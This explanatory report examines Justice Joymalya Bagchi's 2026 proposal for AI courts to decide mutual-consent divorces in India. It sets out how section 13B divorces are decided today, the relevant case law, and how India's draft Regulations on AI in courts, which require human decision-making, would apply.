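# Justice Bagchi's proposal for AI courts to decide mutual-consent divorces in India

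## What Justice Bagchi proposed in Jabalpur

On 21 November 2026 Joymalya Bagchi, a judge of the Supreme Court of India, proposed that AI courts, open day and night, should handle mutual-consent divorces. In these cases husband and wife petition together, and neither has to prove that the other was at fault. At present a human judge hears the couple and issues the decree, the court order that ends the marriage. Bagchi made the proposal in a conference speech in Jabalpur, along with three others on early hearings, routine procedural orders and AI forecasts of how a case will end. He also said that AI should assist judges, not replace them. It is not obvious how this fits with his proposal for divorces, so it is unclear what an AI divorce court would be.

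Bagchi is 60. He joined the Supreme Court on 17 March 2025 and will retire on 2 October 2031, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Chief Justice & Judges* list. He had already been a high court judge for more than 13 years, nearly all of them in Calcutta, with ten months in Andhra Pradesh in 2021, according to Bar and Bench's *Justice Joymalya Bagchi takes oath as Supreme Court judge*. By convention, the longest-serving judge of the court becomes Chief Justice of India, which puts him in line for the post in 2031, according to The Leaflet's *Six noteworthy judgements by Justice Joymalya Bagchi* (2025). A Chief Justice has a large say in how the courts run, so his views on court technology may count for more then.

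Bagchi made the proposal at the first JUSTECH National Conclave, a one-day event that Dharmashastra National Law University organised on technology, AI and access to justice in India. He was chief guest for the morning, and the organisers promised a YouTube livestream, according to Bar and Bench's *DNLU, Jabalpur to host ‘JUSTECH’ National Conclave* (2026). He appeared in a session titled "Algorithmic Justice in the Driver's Seat" with a judge of the Madhya Pradesh High Court and three practising lawyers.

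Bagchi's university talk has no legal force, unlike a Supreme Court judgment, which binds lower courts. His quoted remarks contain no pilot scheme, budget or draft rule. Before any AI divorce court could open, someone with power over marriage law or court procedure would have to take up the idea.

### Four kinds of work

*Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (Roy, 2026) is the most detailed report of the speech. Bagchi said that India should "hive off the mutual divorce cases and have 24/7 AI divorce courts". He argued that this would give people easier access to justice and stop the courts from spending judges' time on "completely non-adjudicatory exercises".

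Bagchi's argument rests mostly on that last phrase. To adjudicate is to settle a dispute by applying law to facts. Bagchi seems to think that a couple who agree to part have no dispute, so a judge has nothing to decide. This is a strong claim, because an Indian court still has things to check before it grants the decree, including whether both spouses really consent. In his quoted remarks, he doesn't say how an AI court would check these things, or whether it would also deal with the money and the children, which many couples have to settle at the same time.

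Bagchi's second proposal is for AI to decide early-hearing applications in both the Supreme Court and the high courts. Cases there can wait years for their turn, and a party files such an application to ask the court to take the case up sooner. Judges now rule on these requests, but Bagchi said the task "should be completely taken away from the human agency." As Roy describes the plan, a tool would decide each request after assessing how long the case has been pending and how soon it ought to finish. It would also consider age (the wording could mean the case's or the litigant's) and other factors, including whether the case involves women.

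This is the bluntest line quoted from the speech about removing people. An order of this kind only moves a case up or down a list. The case's place in that list may be most of what matters to a prisoner awaiting trial or an old man suing for his pension, even though the order looks minor compared with ending a marriage.

Bagchi also proposed using AI for a third group of tasks, the procedural directions that courts constantly issue. These cover when a party must file an affidavit (a written statement made on oath), whether a late party gets more time, and what has to happen before a case is ready to be heard. *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal* (Kumar, 2026) adds clerical jobs such as organising case files and keeping track of hearing dates. Neither account quotes Bagchi on whether a judge would approve each direction before it went out. Such approval matters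 more for directions than for clerical jobs, because a misfiled document is a nuisance but refusing a party more time can prevent it from putting in evidence.

Only the fourth proposal reaches cases that the parties are really fighting. Bagchi suggested that AI should produce predictive verdicts, forecasts of the outcome that the judge would have in hand before argument begins. He named three fields:

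- cheque dishonour cases, which are prosecutions over a cheque that the bank refused to pay;
- land acquisition matters, where the state has taken land and the owner typically contests the price;
- commercial disputes in which one side wants to recover money from the other.

"Let the argument start from there," he said. Here counsel still argue and the judge still rules, but the judge has already seen the machine's forecast. Evidence is needed to establish whether such forecasts are accurate and whether they sway the judge.

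Bagchi's proposals give AI the most freedom where he sees the least to dispute. AI would decide early-hearing requests on its own, while contested money claims would stay with the judge. Divorce by consent fits this pattern less easily because the spouses agree, but the order permanently changes their legal status.

Others at the conclave suggested different limits for AI. Alpesh Kogje, Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, described the physical steps of filing a case and suggested using AI for two early ones, registering new cases and scrutinizing files. Pratap and Nath (2026) report in *Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field?* that he also suggested using it to group cases that raise the same legal issue. All three tasks happen before or around the judge's decision.

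The lawyer S. Gurukrishna Kumar came closer to Bagchi's second proposal. In *Access to a chatbot is not access to justice* (Roy, 2026), he supports AI for much the same task, helping courts work out which cases are urgent. But unlike Bagchi, he would leave the final decision to human judges' discretion.

### The backlog behind the proposal

Bagchi's other reason was the backlog of cases. "We are sitting on a pile of over five crore [50 million] cases," he said. He argued that with the courts' current staff and infrastructure, India will not come close to delivering timely justice without "transformative interventions" by AI.

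His count was, if anything, low. In July 2026 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told Parliament that 5.64 crore (56.4 million) cases were pending, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Pendency is the term for this stock of filed but undecided cases, and the official figures come from a government database, the National Judicial Data Grid.

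India has a single ladder of courts. At the bottom are the district and subordinate courts, where most cases start and where witnesses give evidence. Family courts, the specialised trial courts that hear divorce, maintenance and custody cases in places that have them, stand on this level too. Above them are 25 high courts, each serving one or more states or territories, which mainly hear appeals and challenges to government action. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is at the top. Nearly all the waiting happens at the bottom:

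| Level | Pending in July 2025 | Pending in July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 86,844 | 95,936 |
| High courts | 6.33 million | 6.47 million |
| District and subordinate courts | 46.67 million | 49.9 million |
| All courts | 53.1 million | 56.4 million |

The older column is from a parliamentary reply by the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025). For 2026, the Supreme Court figure is from Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026), and the figures for the courts below it are from Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026). The counts shift from week to week. Kashmir Life, for example, reports 92,755 cases pending in the Supreme Court, about 3,000 fewer than Bar and Bench.

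On these numbers, the district and subordinate courts hold about 88% of the backlog and the Supreme Court holds less than 0.2%. The total grew by about 3.3 million cases in a year, or about 6%, so Indian courts took in roughly 9,000 more cases a day than they finished. Bar and Bench reports that the district courts alone had 81,275 cases that had been waiting for more than thirty years.

The parts of the proposal concern different levels of the court system. Early-hearing applications, as Bagchi framed them, belong to the Supreme Court and the high courts, which together have less than 12% of pending cases. Mutual-consent divorces belong to the lower courts, which have most of the backlog. But the 49.9 million cases there include every sort of civil suit and criminal trial, and the total does not show how many are mutual-consent divorces. The backlog is a good reason to look for ways to save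 court time, but its size does not show that these divorces are the place to find them.

India also has few judges to handle the backlog. A week after the Jabalpur speech, D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said the country had 15 judges for every million people and an average load of about 2,200 cases for each district judge. Jagran's Hindi news report *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* (2026) gives both figures. They are consistent with the national totals, since 49.9 million cases at 2,200 per judge would occupy nearly 23,000 judges, and 15 judges per million people in a country of more than 1.4 billion comes to a little over 21,000.

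Bagchi takes that number of judges as given, but his Supreme Court colleague Justice Dipankar Datta does not. Datta told a panel of lawyers that filings in the court had risen from 43,000 to 75,000 in seven years while the number of judges stayed at 34. He said AI could help with research and preparation, but he distinguished this from the duty of adjudication. According to LiveLaw's *AI May Assist, But Only More Judges Can Match Exploding Supreme Court*, his answer to the backlog is to appoint more judges. India could both appoint more judges and use AI, but the case for letting a machine decide cases is weaker if the shortage of judges is a choice that governments could reverse. Bagchi does not address this when he refers to "given" resources.

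### Would a judge still sign the decree?

The speech can be read in two ways. Bagchi may want the AI system to handle some divorces from petition to decree, with no judge involved. Or he may want it to take the petition, check the papers and draft the order, then leave a judge to review the file and sign the order.

Several of his words favour the version without a judge. To "hive off" a class of cases is to move it out of the ordinary courts altogether. He spoke of AI *courts* rather than AI tools, and of no longer wasting human resources on these cases. His line about taking work away from "the human agency" shows that he is willing to consider decisions made without a person, although he was talking about early hearings, not divorce. Roy understood him this way, and writes of moving routine and predictable cases to "AI adjudication". That phrase is the reporter's own, as is the statement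 in the headline that the AI courts would "decide" the cases.

The promise of a 24-hour service is only limited evidence that AI would grant divorces without a judge. A couple could file at midnight and have software check their papers within minutes, but a judge could still sign the order in the morning.

The best evidence for the version in which a judge signs is a sentence that Kumar quotes: "What we need is AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication." Kumar also describes the divorce idea more mildly than Roy does, as AI helping to manage routine procedure and cut delay. His article appeared on Gulte, a film and politics site, three days after the speech, and would be weak evidence by itself. But in Jagran's *'जज की कुर्सी पर नहीं बैठे एआई'* (2026), a Hindi report from the evening of the speech, Bagchi similarly says that AI may come into the courtroom but should not sit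 in the judge's chair. It is safe to conclude that he gave a warning of this kind.

It is harder to establish what the warning covered. Jagran does not mention the divorce proposal. In Roy's account, Bagchi's caution comes straight after the predictive verdicts, and it may have been aimed mainly at those. But reporters reorder speeches, so a recording of the livestream would be better evidence than any of the three articles.

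Bagchi wants adjudication to be AI-assisted, but he says that mutual-consent divorces are "completely non-adjudicatory". On his account, a machine could grant an agreed divorce without taking the judge's chair, which he warns against, because there is no judging to do. This reading seems the most natural way to make the speech consistent, and it favours the version of the proposal without a judge. The whole proposal then depends on these divorces being non-adjudicatory. If ending a marriage by consent involves even a little adjudication, Bagchi's own rule requires a judge, and the AI court would handle only the administrative work.

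Other senior judges have been clearer that humans must decide cases. In March 2026 the Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, said that the pronouncement of judgments "must remain firmly in human hands", according to Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026). In September Justice N. V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court said that AI could be part of the justice system but not its decision-maker, according to Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). The Supreme Court's AI committee had by then published draft Regulations on AI in courts. The text quoted by the Alternative Law Forum would forbid adjudication without a human-in-the-loop, a person who reviews the output and makes the final decision. The Regulations will not bind any court until an official notification brings them into force, according to the draft posted by the Allahabad High Court, *Regulations for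 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026).

Chandrachud said on 28 November that he would give AI much of the work that Bagchi calls routine, including transcription, listing cases and finding procedural defects. He now thinks "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one", according to Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). Bagchi might well agree, and count mutual-consent divorce as one of the boring uses. But Chandrachud also requires that "a human being decides and signs", which would rule out a court with no judge.

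## How a mutual-consent divorce is decided today

Bagchi called mutual-consent divorces "completely non-adjudicatory". Whether he is right depends on what a family court judge does in these cases. The main law is section 13B of the Hindu Marriage Act, 1955, which also covers Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs. Parliament added the section in 1976. Until then, a Hindu seeking a divorce had to prove a ground for it in court, even when both spouses wanted to part.

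The couple must first live apart for a year. They then file a joint petition and appear in court for the first motion. After a cooling-off period, they make the second motion, which must come between six and eighteen months after the date of the petition. If nobody has withdrawn the petition by then, the judge looks into it and, if satisfied, grants the decree, which takes effect that day.

Section 13B, quoted in full in the Delhi High Court's *Shiksha Kumari v. Santosh Kumar* (2025), requires the judge to grant the decree "on being satisfied" that the marriage took place and that the petition is true. The judge decides this "after hearing the parties and after making such inquiry as it thinks fit". The judge therefore has to hear the couple but has wide freedom over how hard to question them, so the inquiry could be five questions or a morning of evidence.

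Section 23 of the same Act also requires the judge to be satisfied that nobody obtained either spouse's consent by force, fraud or undue influence. This applies even when neither spouse opposes the divorce, so a judge can't take two signatures alone as proof of agreement. LawWeb (2017) reproduces a judgment in which a lawyer challenged a divorce decree, arguing that the family court had never applied this test.

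### The year apart

Under the Supreme Court of India's decision in *Sureshta Devi v. Om Prakash* (1991), a petition must establish that the couple have lived separately for the year immediately before it was filed, have not been able to live together, and have agreed to end the marriage. Two people who share a flat can be living separately if they have stopped behaving as husband and wife. A couple in different cities may still count as living together.

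This definition depends on private behaviour and intentions, and in *Kumari Vagisha v. Kumar Sangam* (2026) a couple who both wanted to divorce failed to meet it. They had married in April 2021 and filed jointly on 11 May 2023, stating that they had lived apart since March 2022. When questioned in court, the husband said they had had marital relations on 15 March 2023, eight weeks before filing, and the family court dismissed the petition. On appeal, the wife's lawyer argued that the husband had spoken "in a huff" and that the judge had not bothered to take the wife's statement. The Patna High Court upheld the dismissal in April 2026 and told the couple to file again.

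By then, nearly three years had passed since the first petition, partly because the wife appealed about 410 days late. The couple could have filed a fresh petition in March 2024 if they had stayed apart until then.

The couple's petition claimed the full year and the husband had sworn to it in an affidavit, so software that read only the documents would have passed the case. The problem came out because the judge asked a question and the husband's answer hurt his own case.

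The Delhi High Court has less confidence in this check. In *Shiksha Kumari* it remarked in passing that a court can verify the separation only if the marriage is less than a year old. Otherwise, it said, the couple's shared assertion is enough, and verification is "all but illusive". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in Patna, but both courts are partly right. The check catches couples who are candid or badly prepared, but it may do little against those willing to lie, because a judge has almost no way to disprove a story that both spouses stick to.

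### The first motion and the attempt at settlement

At the first motion, the judge usually takes a statement from each spouse and records the terms of their agreement. The terms can be elaborate. The Patna couple had agreed that the husband would pay the wife ₹2 million and put ₹200,000 on deposit for their daughter, who would live with her mother. The wife would give up any claim to his property and either withdraw a criminal case against him and his relatives or help him end it. He would pay half of the ₹2 million before the petition and deposit the rest with a court, which would release it only after the divorce case ended.

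Section 13B does not require such a deal. But when there is one, the divorce decree is part of an exchange, and one spouse may have much more to lose than the other if the deal falls through. A judge deciding whether consent is free therefore has reason to read the terms as well as check the signatures.

The Family Courts Act, 1984 also requires the family court to help the parties reach a settlement where it can, and section 23 of the Hindu Marriage Act requires it to attempt a reconciliation. When both spouses want to leave, the court usually sends them to a mediator, who finds out whether they might stay together and, if not, whether they have agreed on everything else.

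Courts vary in how seriously they take this. In *Champa Kumari v. Vishant Sagar* (2026), a Ranchi case that reached the Jharkhand High Court, the family court took up the petition on 13 June 2024 and sent the couple to mediation. In a report dated the same day, the mediator recorded that both stood by their decision. Even by the petition's account, they had been apart for barely a year, and a single session may be easier to justify for a couple who have been apart for ten years.

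### Changing one's mind

The cooling-off period gives each spouse time to reconsider, and either can stop the divorce alone. High courts had disagreed over whether a spouse who had signed the joint petition could later back out. The Supreme Court of India settled this in *Sureshta Devi*, ruling that filing the petition does not by itself end the marriage, that both spouses must make the second motion, and that their consent must last until the court passes the decree.

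In 1997 another two-judge bench of the Supreme Court of India said that parts of *Sureshta Devi* were "very wide" and might need reconsideration, but the court reaffirmed the ruling in 2009. In a later case, a wife had changed her mind and wanted to stay married, especially for the sake of the couple's only child. The court wrote that the 1991 view still "holds the field".

The Delhi High Court recently held that a court cannot force a spouse who has withdrawn consent to go through with a mutual-consent divorce, even if the couple had reached a settlement through mediation (Thapliyal, 2026, *Spouse Can't Be Forced To Proceed With Mutual Divorce After Withdrawing Consent*). In 2025, according to Verdictum, the same court called mutual consent "not a mere procedural formality but a substantive statutory requirement".

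An AI divorce court therefore could not rely only on a consent form completed at the start. A person or a program would have to establish that both spouses still agree on the day the marriage ends. Software could easily ask them again, but it would be harder to tell who typed "yes" and whether the answer reflected real consent.

### Shortening the wait

For decades only the Supreme Court could skip the six months, under its special constitutional powers. That changed in 2017 with *Amardeep Singh v. Harveen Kaur*, which concerned a couple who had been apart for more than eight years. The Supreme Court held that the waiting period was "directory" and not mandatory, so that any court hearing such a petition may waive it. As the Delhi High Court sets out the ruling, a judge should consider whether:

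- the couple had already been apart for eighteen months before the first motion (the required year plus the six months);
- mediation and other efforts to reunite them have failed, and more would be pointless;
- they have genuinely settled alimony, custody and any other dispute;
- waiting would only prolong their agony.

The couple can apply for a waiver one week after the first motion.

Many judges then treated these four points as conditions that every couple had to meet. One family court refused a waiver on 12 October 2021 and told the couple to return on 4 April 2022 to give their second-motion statements. On appeal, the Supreme Court of India (2021) ruled in *Amit Kumar v. Suman Beniwal* that the list was only illustrative. A judge must waive the period if all four points are met and may still waive it if fewer are. The court added eight factors, including the length of the marriage,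 whether there are children, and whether the couple reached their settlement without coercion or pressure.

Some courts still wrongly refuse to waive the cooling-off period, despite the ruling in *Amardeep Singh*. In January 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court refused a waiver to a couple who both wanted one. The Supreme Court of India reversed that decision less than three weeks later in *Misha Somani v. Rituraj Somani* (2026), holding that the High Court had misread *Amardeep Singh*, and granted the divorce itself. In August a trial judge at Alipore, in Kolkata, turned down another joint request, according to the Calcutta High Court's *Soumik Sen v. Ria Dutta Sen* (2026). By October the Madhya Pradesh High Court had overturned a family court's order and held that couples need not complete the cooling-off period in every case, according to Nai Dunia's *MP हाई कोर्ट का बड़ा फैसला* (2026).

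These refusals lend Bagchi's proposal some support, because a couple's chance of a waiver seems to depend partly on which judge they get, and a single system used everywhere might at least treat similar cases alike. But the Supreme Court keeps correcting the use of *Amardeep Singh* as a checklist, which is the easiest approach to turn into software. A more capable AI system could weigh all the factors together, as *Amit Kumar* requires, but it would then be exercising a judge's discretion, which is hard to describe as non-adjudicatory work.

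Article 142 of the Constitution gives the Supreme Court a wider power to make any order needed to do "complete justice" in a case before it. In *Shilpa Shailesh v. Varun Sreenivasan* (2023; spelled *Shilpa Sailesh* in other judgments), five judges held that the court can grant a mutual-consent divorce without a second motion and quash related criminal cases at the same time. The Supreme Court Observer's *SC’s Power To Directly Grant Divorce* explains that the court can also dissolve a marriage that has broken down irretrievably. Family courts do not have this Article 142 power, so an AI divorce court doing their work would not have it either.

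### Waiving the year apart

The most recent change came on 17 December 2025, when three judges of the Delhi High Court held in *Shiksha Kumari* that a court may let a couple petition before they have been apart for a year. The court may also waive the six-month wait after filing, but it has to consider each waiver separately. The decree can then take effect at once. A 2013 Delhi ruling had allowed early petitions but made the couple wait out the year before the divorce became final.

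The judges warned that couples cannot have this waiver "merely for the asking". The case must involve exceptional hardship to the petitioner or exceptional depravity by the other spouse. The court must also consider whether the spouses are mature enough to understand what they are doing, whether anyone has pressured them, whether they might reconcile and whether they are hiding anything. These considerations come from a 2003 case in which the judge questioned the couple in person.

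The Delhi High Court considered arguments for and against requiring a year apart. Keeping two adults in a failed marriage may infringe their dignity and privacy and hurt their chances of remarrying. But a year apart can prevent an impulsive divorce and give people time to get away from the influence of relatives, and without it the court can be less sure that their consent is voluntary. The judges firmly favoured autonomy, treating consent as the essential ingredient of section 13B and the timelines as less important.

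The Delhi High Court's reasoning is open to challenge. The hardship exception comes from section 14 of the Act, which bars divorce petitions in the first year after the wedding, whereas section 13B requires a year of separation. The exception suits couples who part within days of marrying, because both rules apply to them. In January 2026, for example, SCC Online (2026) reported that the court had waived the year for a couple who had never lived together. It is less clear how the exception helps a couple who have been married for ten years and separated last month. The Supreme Court may also disagree with the High Court, since it treated the year apart as a precondition in *Sureshta Devi*. The Rajasthan High Court has taken a similar view to Delhi's, but courts in other states do not have to follow either of them.

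As the fixed waiting periods have weakened, mutual-consent divorces have come to depend more on the judge's assessment of the couple, which fits poorly with Bagchi's description. In 1991, the dates alone showed whether a couple had waited long enough. Since 2017, judges have been able to waive first one period and then, at least in Delhi, the other, after assessing hardship, pressure and the chances of a reunion.

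### The final hearing

If the couple still agree at the second motion, the judge hears them again and decides whether to grant the decree. In *Amardeep Singh* the Supreme Court allowed family courts to hear these couples by video, and to let a parent or sibling represent a spouse who has a good reason to be absent. Allowing a parent to represent a spouse may make free consent harder to test, since the parent may be the one applying pressure. Later in 2017, in *Santhini v. Vijaya Venketesh*, a larger bench was more cautious about matrimonial cases in general. It held that a family court may use video once settlement efforts have failed and both spouses agree to it.

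A human judge can also get basic facts wrong. In the Ranchi case, the decree gave the wedding date as 21 April 2023 and the start of the separation as 1 June 2023. The wife told the Jharkhand High Court they had married on 21 April 2024. If so, the joint petition was filed 52 days after the wedding. The decree came on 17 August 2024, 66 days after the petition. She also said she had signed papers under duress in hospital without knowing what they were, and that she learned of the divorce when her husband sent her a copy of the decree.

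The Jharkhand High Court set aside a mutual-consent divorce decree, according to LiveLaw's *Jharkhand High Court Sets Aside Mutual Consent Divorce Decree* (2026). It held that people ordinarily can't appeal against such a decree, but can when consent or the legal safeguards are in question. This limit on appeals makes the first decision more important than in most cases, because a mistake is harder to undo.

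If the wife's date is right, a program that required proof of the marriage and compared the dates would have done better than the family court. This is a good argument for automating that check, but it does not show that the program could have determined whether she had agreed to anything.

### Couples under other marriage laws

India has no single divorce law, so an AI divorce court would need several sets of rules. Couples of different faiths, and others who choose a civil marriage, can marry under the Special Marriage Act, 1954. Its sections 28 and 29 match sections 13B and 14 of the Hindu Marriage Act, and the Delhi High Court confirmed in *Shahbaz Khan v. Komal Shresth* (2026) that the same principles on waiver apply.

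That case also shows that a waiver can come too late to save much time. The couple married on 25 August 2025 and never lived together. The husband's father collapsed when he learned of the marriage, and the wife hid it from her family. In October, a family court refused to let them petition early, finding no exceptional hardship. The Delhi High Court reversed this on 29 May 2026, less than three months before they would have completed the year. They then had to return to the family court for the first motion.

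Christians divorce by mutual consent under section 10A of the Divorce Act, 1869. Parliament's 2001 text requires the couple to live apart for two years and then wait between two motions, as Hindus do. The Kerala High Court cut the two years to one in 2010, and in 2022 it struck down the remaining year as unconstitutional. The law that applies to a Christian couple may therefore depend on where they file.

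Parsis, members of India's Zoroastrian community, divorce by mutual consent under section 32B of the Parsi Marriage and Divorce Act, 1936. The couple must have lived apart for a year, but they don't have to file a second motion or wait six months. The judge must still hear the couple, make an inquiry and find that nobody obtained consent by force or fraud.

Muslim law differs most from section 13B, because a couple can end their marriage without a court by *mubarat*, an agreement between husband and wife. They may later ask a family court to declare that they are no longer married, and the court then has to check only that a valid agreement exists. Uttarakhand is an exception, because its Uniform Civil Code has required nearly everyone to divorce through a court since January 2025. Bagchi could fairly cite *mubarat* as a form of agreed divorce that already needs no judge's decision, although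 the marriage ends by the spouses' own act and not, as under section 13B, by a court's decree.

### One couple's dates

In a hypothetical case, a Hindu husband and wife stop living as spouses on 1 March 2025. They file a joint petition on 9 March 2026, just over a year later, and the family court hears the first motion on 23 March. A mediator reports that they won't reconcile and that they have agreed on money and where their son will live.

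The six months run from the date of the petition, not from the first hearing, so the couple can make the second motion between 9 September 2026 and 9 September 2027. They make it on the first possible day. The judge hears them on 21 September, asks each whether they still want the divorce and whether anyone has pressured them into it, and grants the decree.

The case took 196 days from petition to decree, and the law required 184 of them. Without a waiver, the court could not have shortened that wait by sitting longer hours.

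Suppose the couple asks for a waiver of the six-month wait on 30 March 2026, a week after the first motion. They had been apart for only about a year when they filed, so they do not meet the first condition in *Amardeep Singh*, but the judge may still agree under *Amit Kumar*. If the judge grants the waiver and hears the second motion on 6 April, the marriage ends 24 weeks sooner than it would after the full wait. If they have to wait instead, and the wife tells the court on 14 September that she has changed her mind, the court cannot grant the decree, regardless of what she signed in March.

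### Which steps need judgement

The table sorts the steps under section 13B into clerical checks, legal tests and judgements about people. A clerical check compares documents or dates, and a legal test applies a definition to facts. A judgement about people requires a view of what the spouses want, understand or are likely to do. Steps that could go under two headings are listed according to their hardest part.

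| Step | What the court has to establish | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Joint petition | Both spouses have signed and the papers are complete | Clerical check |
| Proof of marriage | The wedding took place, and on what date | Clerical check, unless someone disputes it |
| Year apart | They stopped living as husband and wife for the whole year before filing | Legal test, resting mostly on their word |
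| Waiver of the year | There is exceptional hardship or depravity, and reconciliation is unlikely | Judgement about people |
| Attempt at settlement | Whether they might stay together, and what they still dispute | Judgement about people |
| Cooling-off period | The second motion falls between six and eighteen months after the petition | Clerical check |
| Waiver of the six months | Waiting would serve no purpose, and the settlement is genuine | Judgement about people |
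| Second motion | Both spouses still want the divorce | Judgement about people |
| Section 23 | Nobody obtained consent by force, fraud or undue influence | Judgement about people |
| Truth of the petition | The facts meet the conditions of section 13B | Legal test |
| Drawing up the decree | The order matches the ruling and any agreed terms | Clerical check |

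## Whether Indian law would let an AI system grant a divorce

An AI system cannot grant a divorce under current Indian law. Section 13B gives that power to a court, and Indian courts consist of judges. The draft Regulations would also forbid any court from letting AI decide a case without a human. But they would allow much of what Bagchi described, including an AI system that prepares the file and drafts the decree for a judge to review and sign.

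These are the Supreme Court's first attempt to set rules on AI for Indian courts in general, according to The Leaflet's *Explained*. The court's AI Committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and in mid-June extended the deadline for public comments from 20 June to 15 July. The extension notice, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), accompanies the full text.

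No final version of the rules seems to have followed. Jagran, reporting in Hindi, still described them as a draft on 24 November, three days after Bagchi's speech, and Chandrachud did the same on 28 November. Once the rules are final, the Chief Justice of India will choose when they start to apply to the Supreme Court. The Chief Justice of each high court will choose the date for that court and the courts below it, so family courts in different states could come under the rules at different times.

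### What counts as adjudication

The draft Regulations divide a court's work into adjudicatory and administrative functions. Under regulation 3(1)(a), work is adjudicatory if it directly involves applying law to facts to determine "the rights, liabilities, status, or obligations of any party". Everything else is administrative, including registering cases, preparing the daily list, issuing notices, computing fees and checking new filings for defects.

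A mutual-consent divorce is adjudicatory under this definition, mainly because of the word "status". The decree changes the couple's status from married to unmarried and frees them to remarry. Before granting it, the judge applies the conditions in section 13B to the couple's history, including whether they lived apart for a year. The definition also lists the hearing and disposal of petitions as an example of adjudicatory work, with no exception for petitions that both sides support.

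Regulation 3(1)(a) applies whether or not there is a dispute. Bagchi used "non-adjudicatory" to mean that husband and wife agree, which is a reasonable everyday use of the word, but in regulation 8(3) of the draft it means administrative. A judge using the draft's meaning could call the filing of a divorce petition non-adjudicatory, but not the decree.

Under section 13B, the judge has to be satisfied that the petition is true and may refuse the decree, as the family court in the Patna case did. Someone therefore has to decide each petition, even if the answer is nearly always yes. Bagchi could reply that a court *determines* something only when the answer is open, and that here the spouses settle their own status and the court records it. That would be a good argument if the spouses' signatures alone were enough for a divorce.

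### What the draft would forbid

Once the decree counts as adjudication, a court with no judge conflicts with several rules. Regulation 4 limits AI to assisting and gives ultimate authority over law, fact and justice exclusively to judicial officers. Regulation 20(1)(b) forbids a court to reach any judgment, order or finding by algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated analysis. Regulation 20(1)(c) forbids AI to adjudicate in any matter without a human in the loop. Even with a human in the loop, the judge must treat the AI's output as advice and evaluate the question independently.

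Nobody in the court system could waive these bans. Regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax most of the rules for a particular court or AI system, but not the prohibitions listed in regulation 20, which regulation 20(2) makes absolute. Even a small pilot with couples who had volunteered would break the rules if no judge decided the cases. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act classes many uses of AI by courts as high-risk and regulates them instead of banning them, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*.

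Regulation 8(1) creates a different problem because it assumes that an officer makes the decision with AI's help. That officer is solely accountable for the decision and cannot excuse a plainly wrong one by blaming the system's opacity or a hallucination (content the AI invented). A high court could appoint someone to supervise the software, but that person would be accountable for hundreds of divorces they had not decided.

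The table applies these rules to four versions of the AI divorce court.

| What the AI system does | What the judge does | Under the draft Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the decree | Nothing | Forbidden |
| Grants the decree | Looks at the case only if a spouse complains | Forbidden, since human review must cover every case |
| Prepares the file and drafts the decree | Reviews the case, decides and signs | Allowed, if the high court's AI committee approves |
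| Helps couples file at any hour and checks their papers | Everything else | Allowed on the same condition |

The last two versions differ in how much the committee would have to explain. Regulation 19's list of permitted uses includes checking papers and helping with filing, but not drafting a decree. The list is only illustrative, so the committee could still approve drafting, but it would have to record its reasons.

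The draft also limits the advice that software could give a judge. A judge deciding whether to waive the cooling-off period usually wants to know whether the couple might get back together, but regulation 20(1)(f) forbids courts to use AI to predict how the parties will behave. Regulation 20(1)(d) also bars AI from assessing either spouse's credibility. An AI system could set out how long the couple have been apart and what they told the mediator, but the judge would have to assess whether they are telling the truth and whether they might reconcile.

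### How closely the judge must look

The forbidden and permitted versions may differ little in practice. The draft's human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to verify the AI's output, but it does not specify whether the judge must read the petition or may rely on the system's summary of it.

Suppose a judge receives forty draft decrees one morning, reads only an AI summary of each, and signs them all. This arguably breaches regulation 20(1)(b), since the judge has relied solely on AI-generated material. The breach would be hard to detect because the decrees would look the same as ones the judge had checked carefully.

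Regulation 8(3) makes this less clear. It requires reasonable care in verifying AI output but lets the responsible officer skip verification if they give written reasons. In a divorce case, this exception should give way to regulation 20, which requires an independent evaluation in every case. It would be better if the final version stated this explicitly.

Weak checking has already caused trouble in Indian courts. In July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the rulings of a company law tribunal and its appeal tribunal because they rested on precedents that AI had made up. The court began its judgment, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), by remarking that this was "yet again" such a case. Some of the precedents did not exist, and others carried invented extracts. According to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*,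 the bank told the court on affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal did not notice the fabrications either.

Human adjudicators at two levels signed decisions that cited invented law, so a human signature did not guarantee that anyone had checked the citations. The draft would introduce a formal duty to verify AI output, which these adjudicators did not have, and a few notorious cases don't show how often this happens.

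A more recent example comes from Madhya Pradesh, the state where Bagchi spoke. Ten days after his speech, Pahwa (2026) reported in *MP High Court Order Indicates Use Of AI Prompt* that a judge appeared to have used AI to draft an order published on the High Court's website, about the valuation of a lawsuit and the court fees due on it. Judges may therefore already be signing orders drafted by AI, which is the milder version of Bagchi's proposal. If part of a prompt did remain in the published order, nobody can have read the final text very closely.

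### Rulings that apply already

The judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* binds courts now, whatever happens to the draft Regulations. Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe accepted AI as an aid to adjudication but insisted that judicial decisions stay under "total and absolute" human control, according to Kashmir Life's *SC Sets Aside Orders in Jammu and Kashmir Bank Case*. The draft unsurprisingly agrees with the judgment, since Narasimha also chairs the committee that wrote it.

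Because the case was about fake precedents, not automated decisions, a later bench could treat the remark about human control as broader than the case required and therefore not strictly binding. A family court that let software grant divorces would still be taking a large risk.

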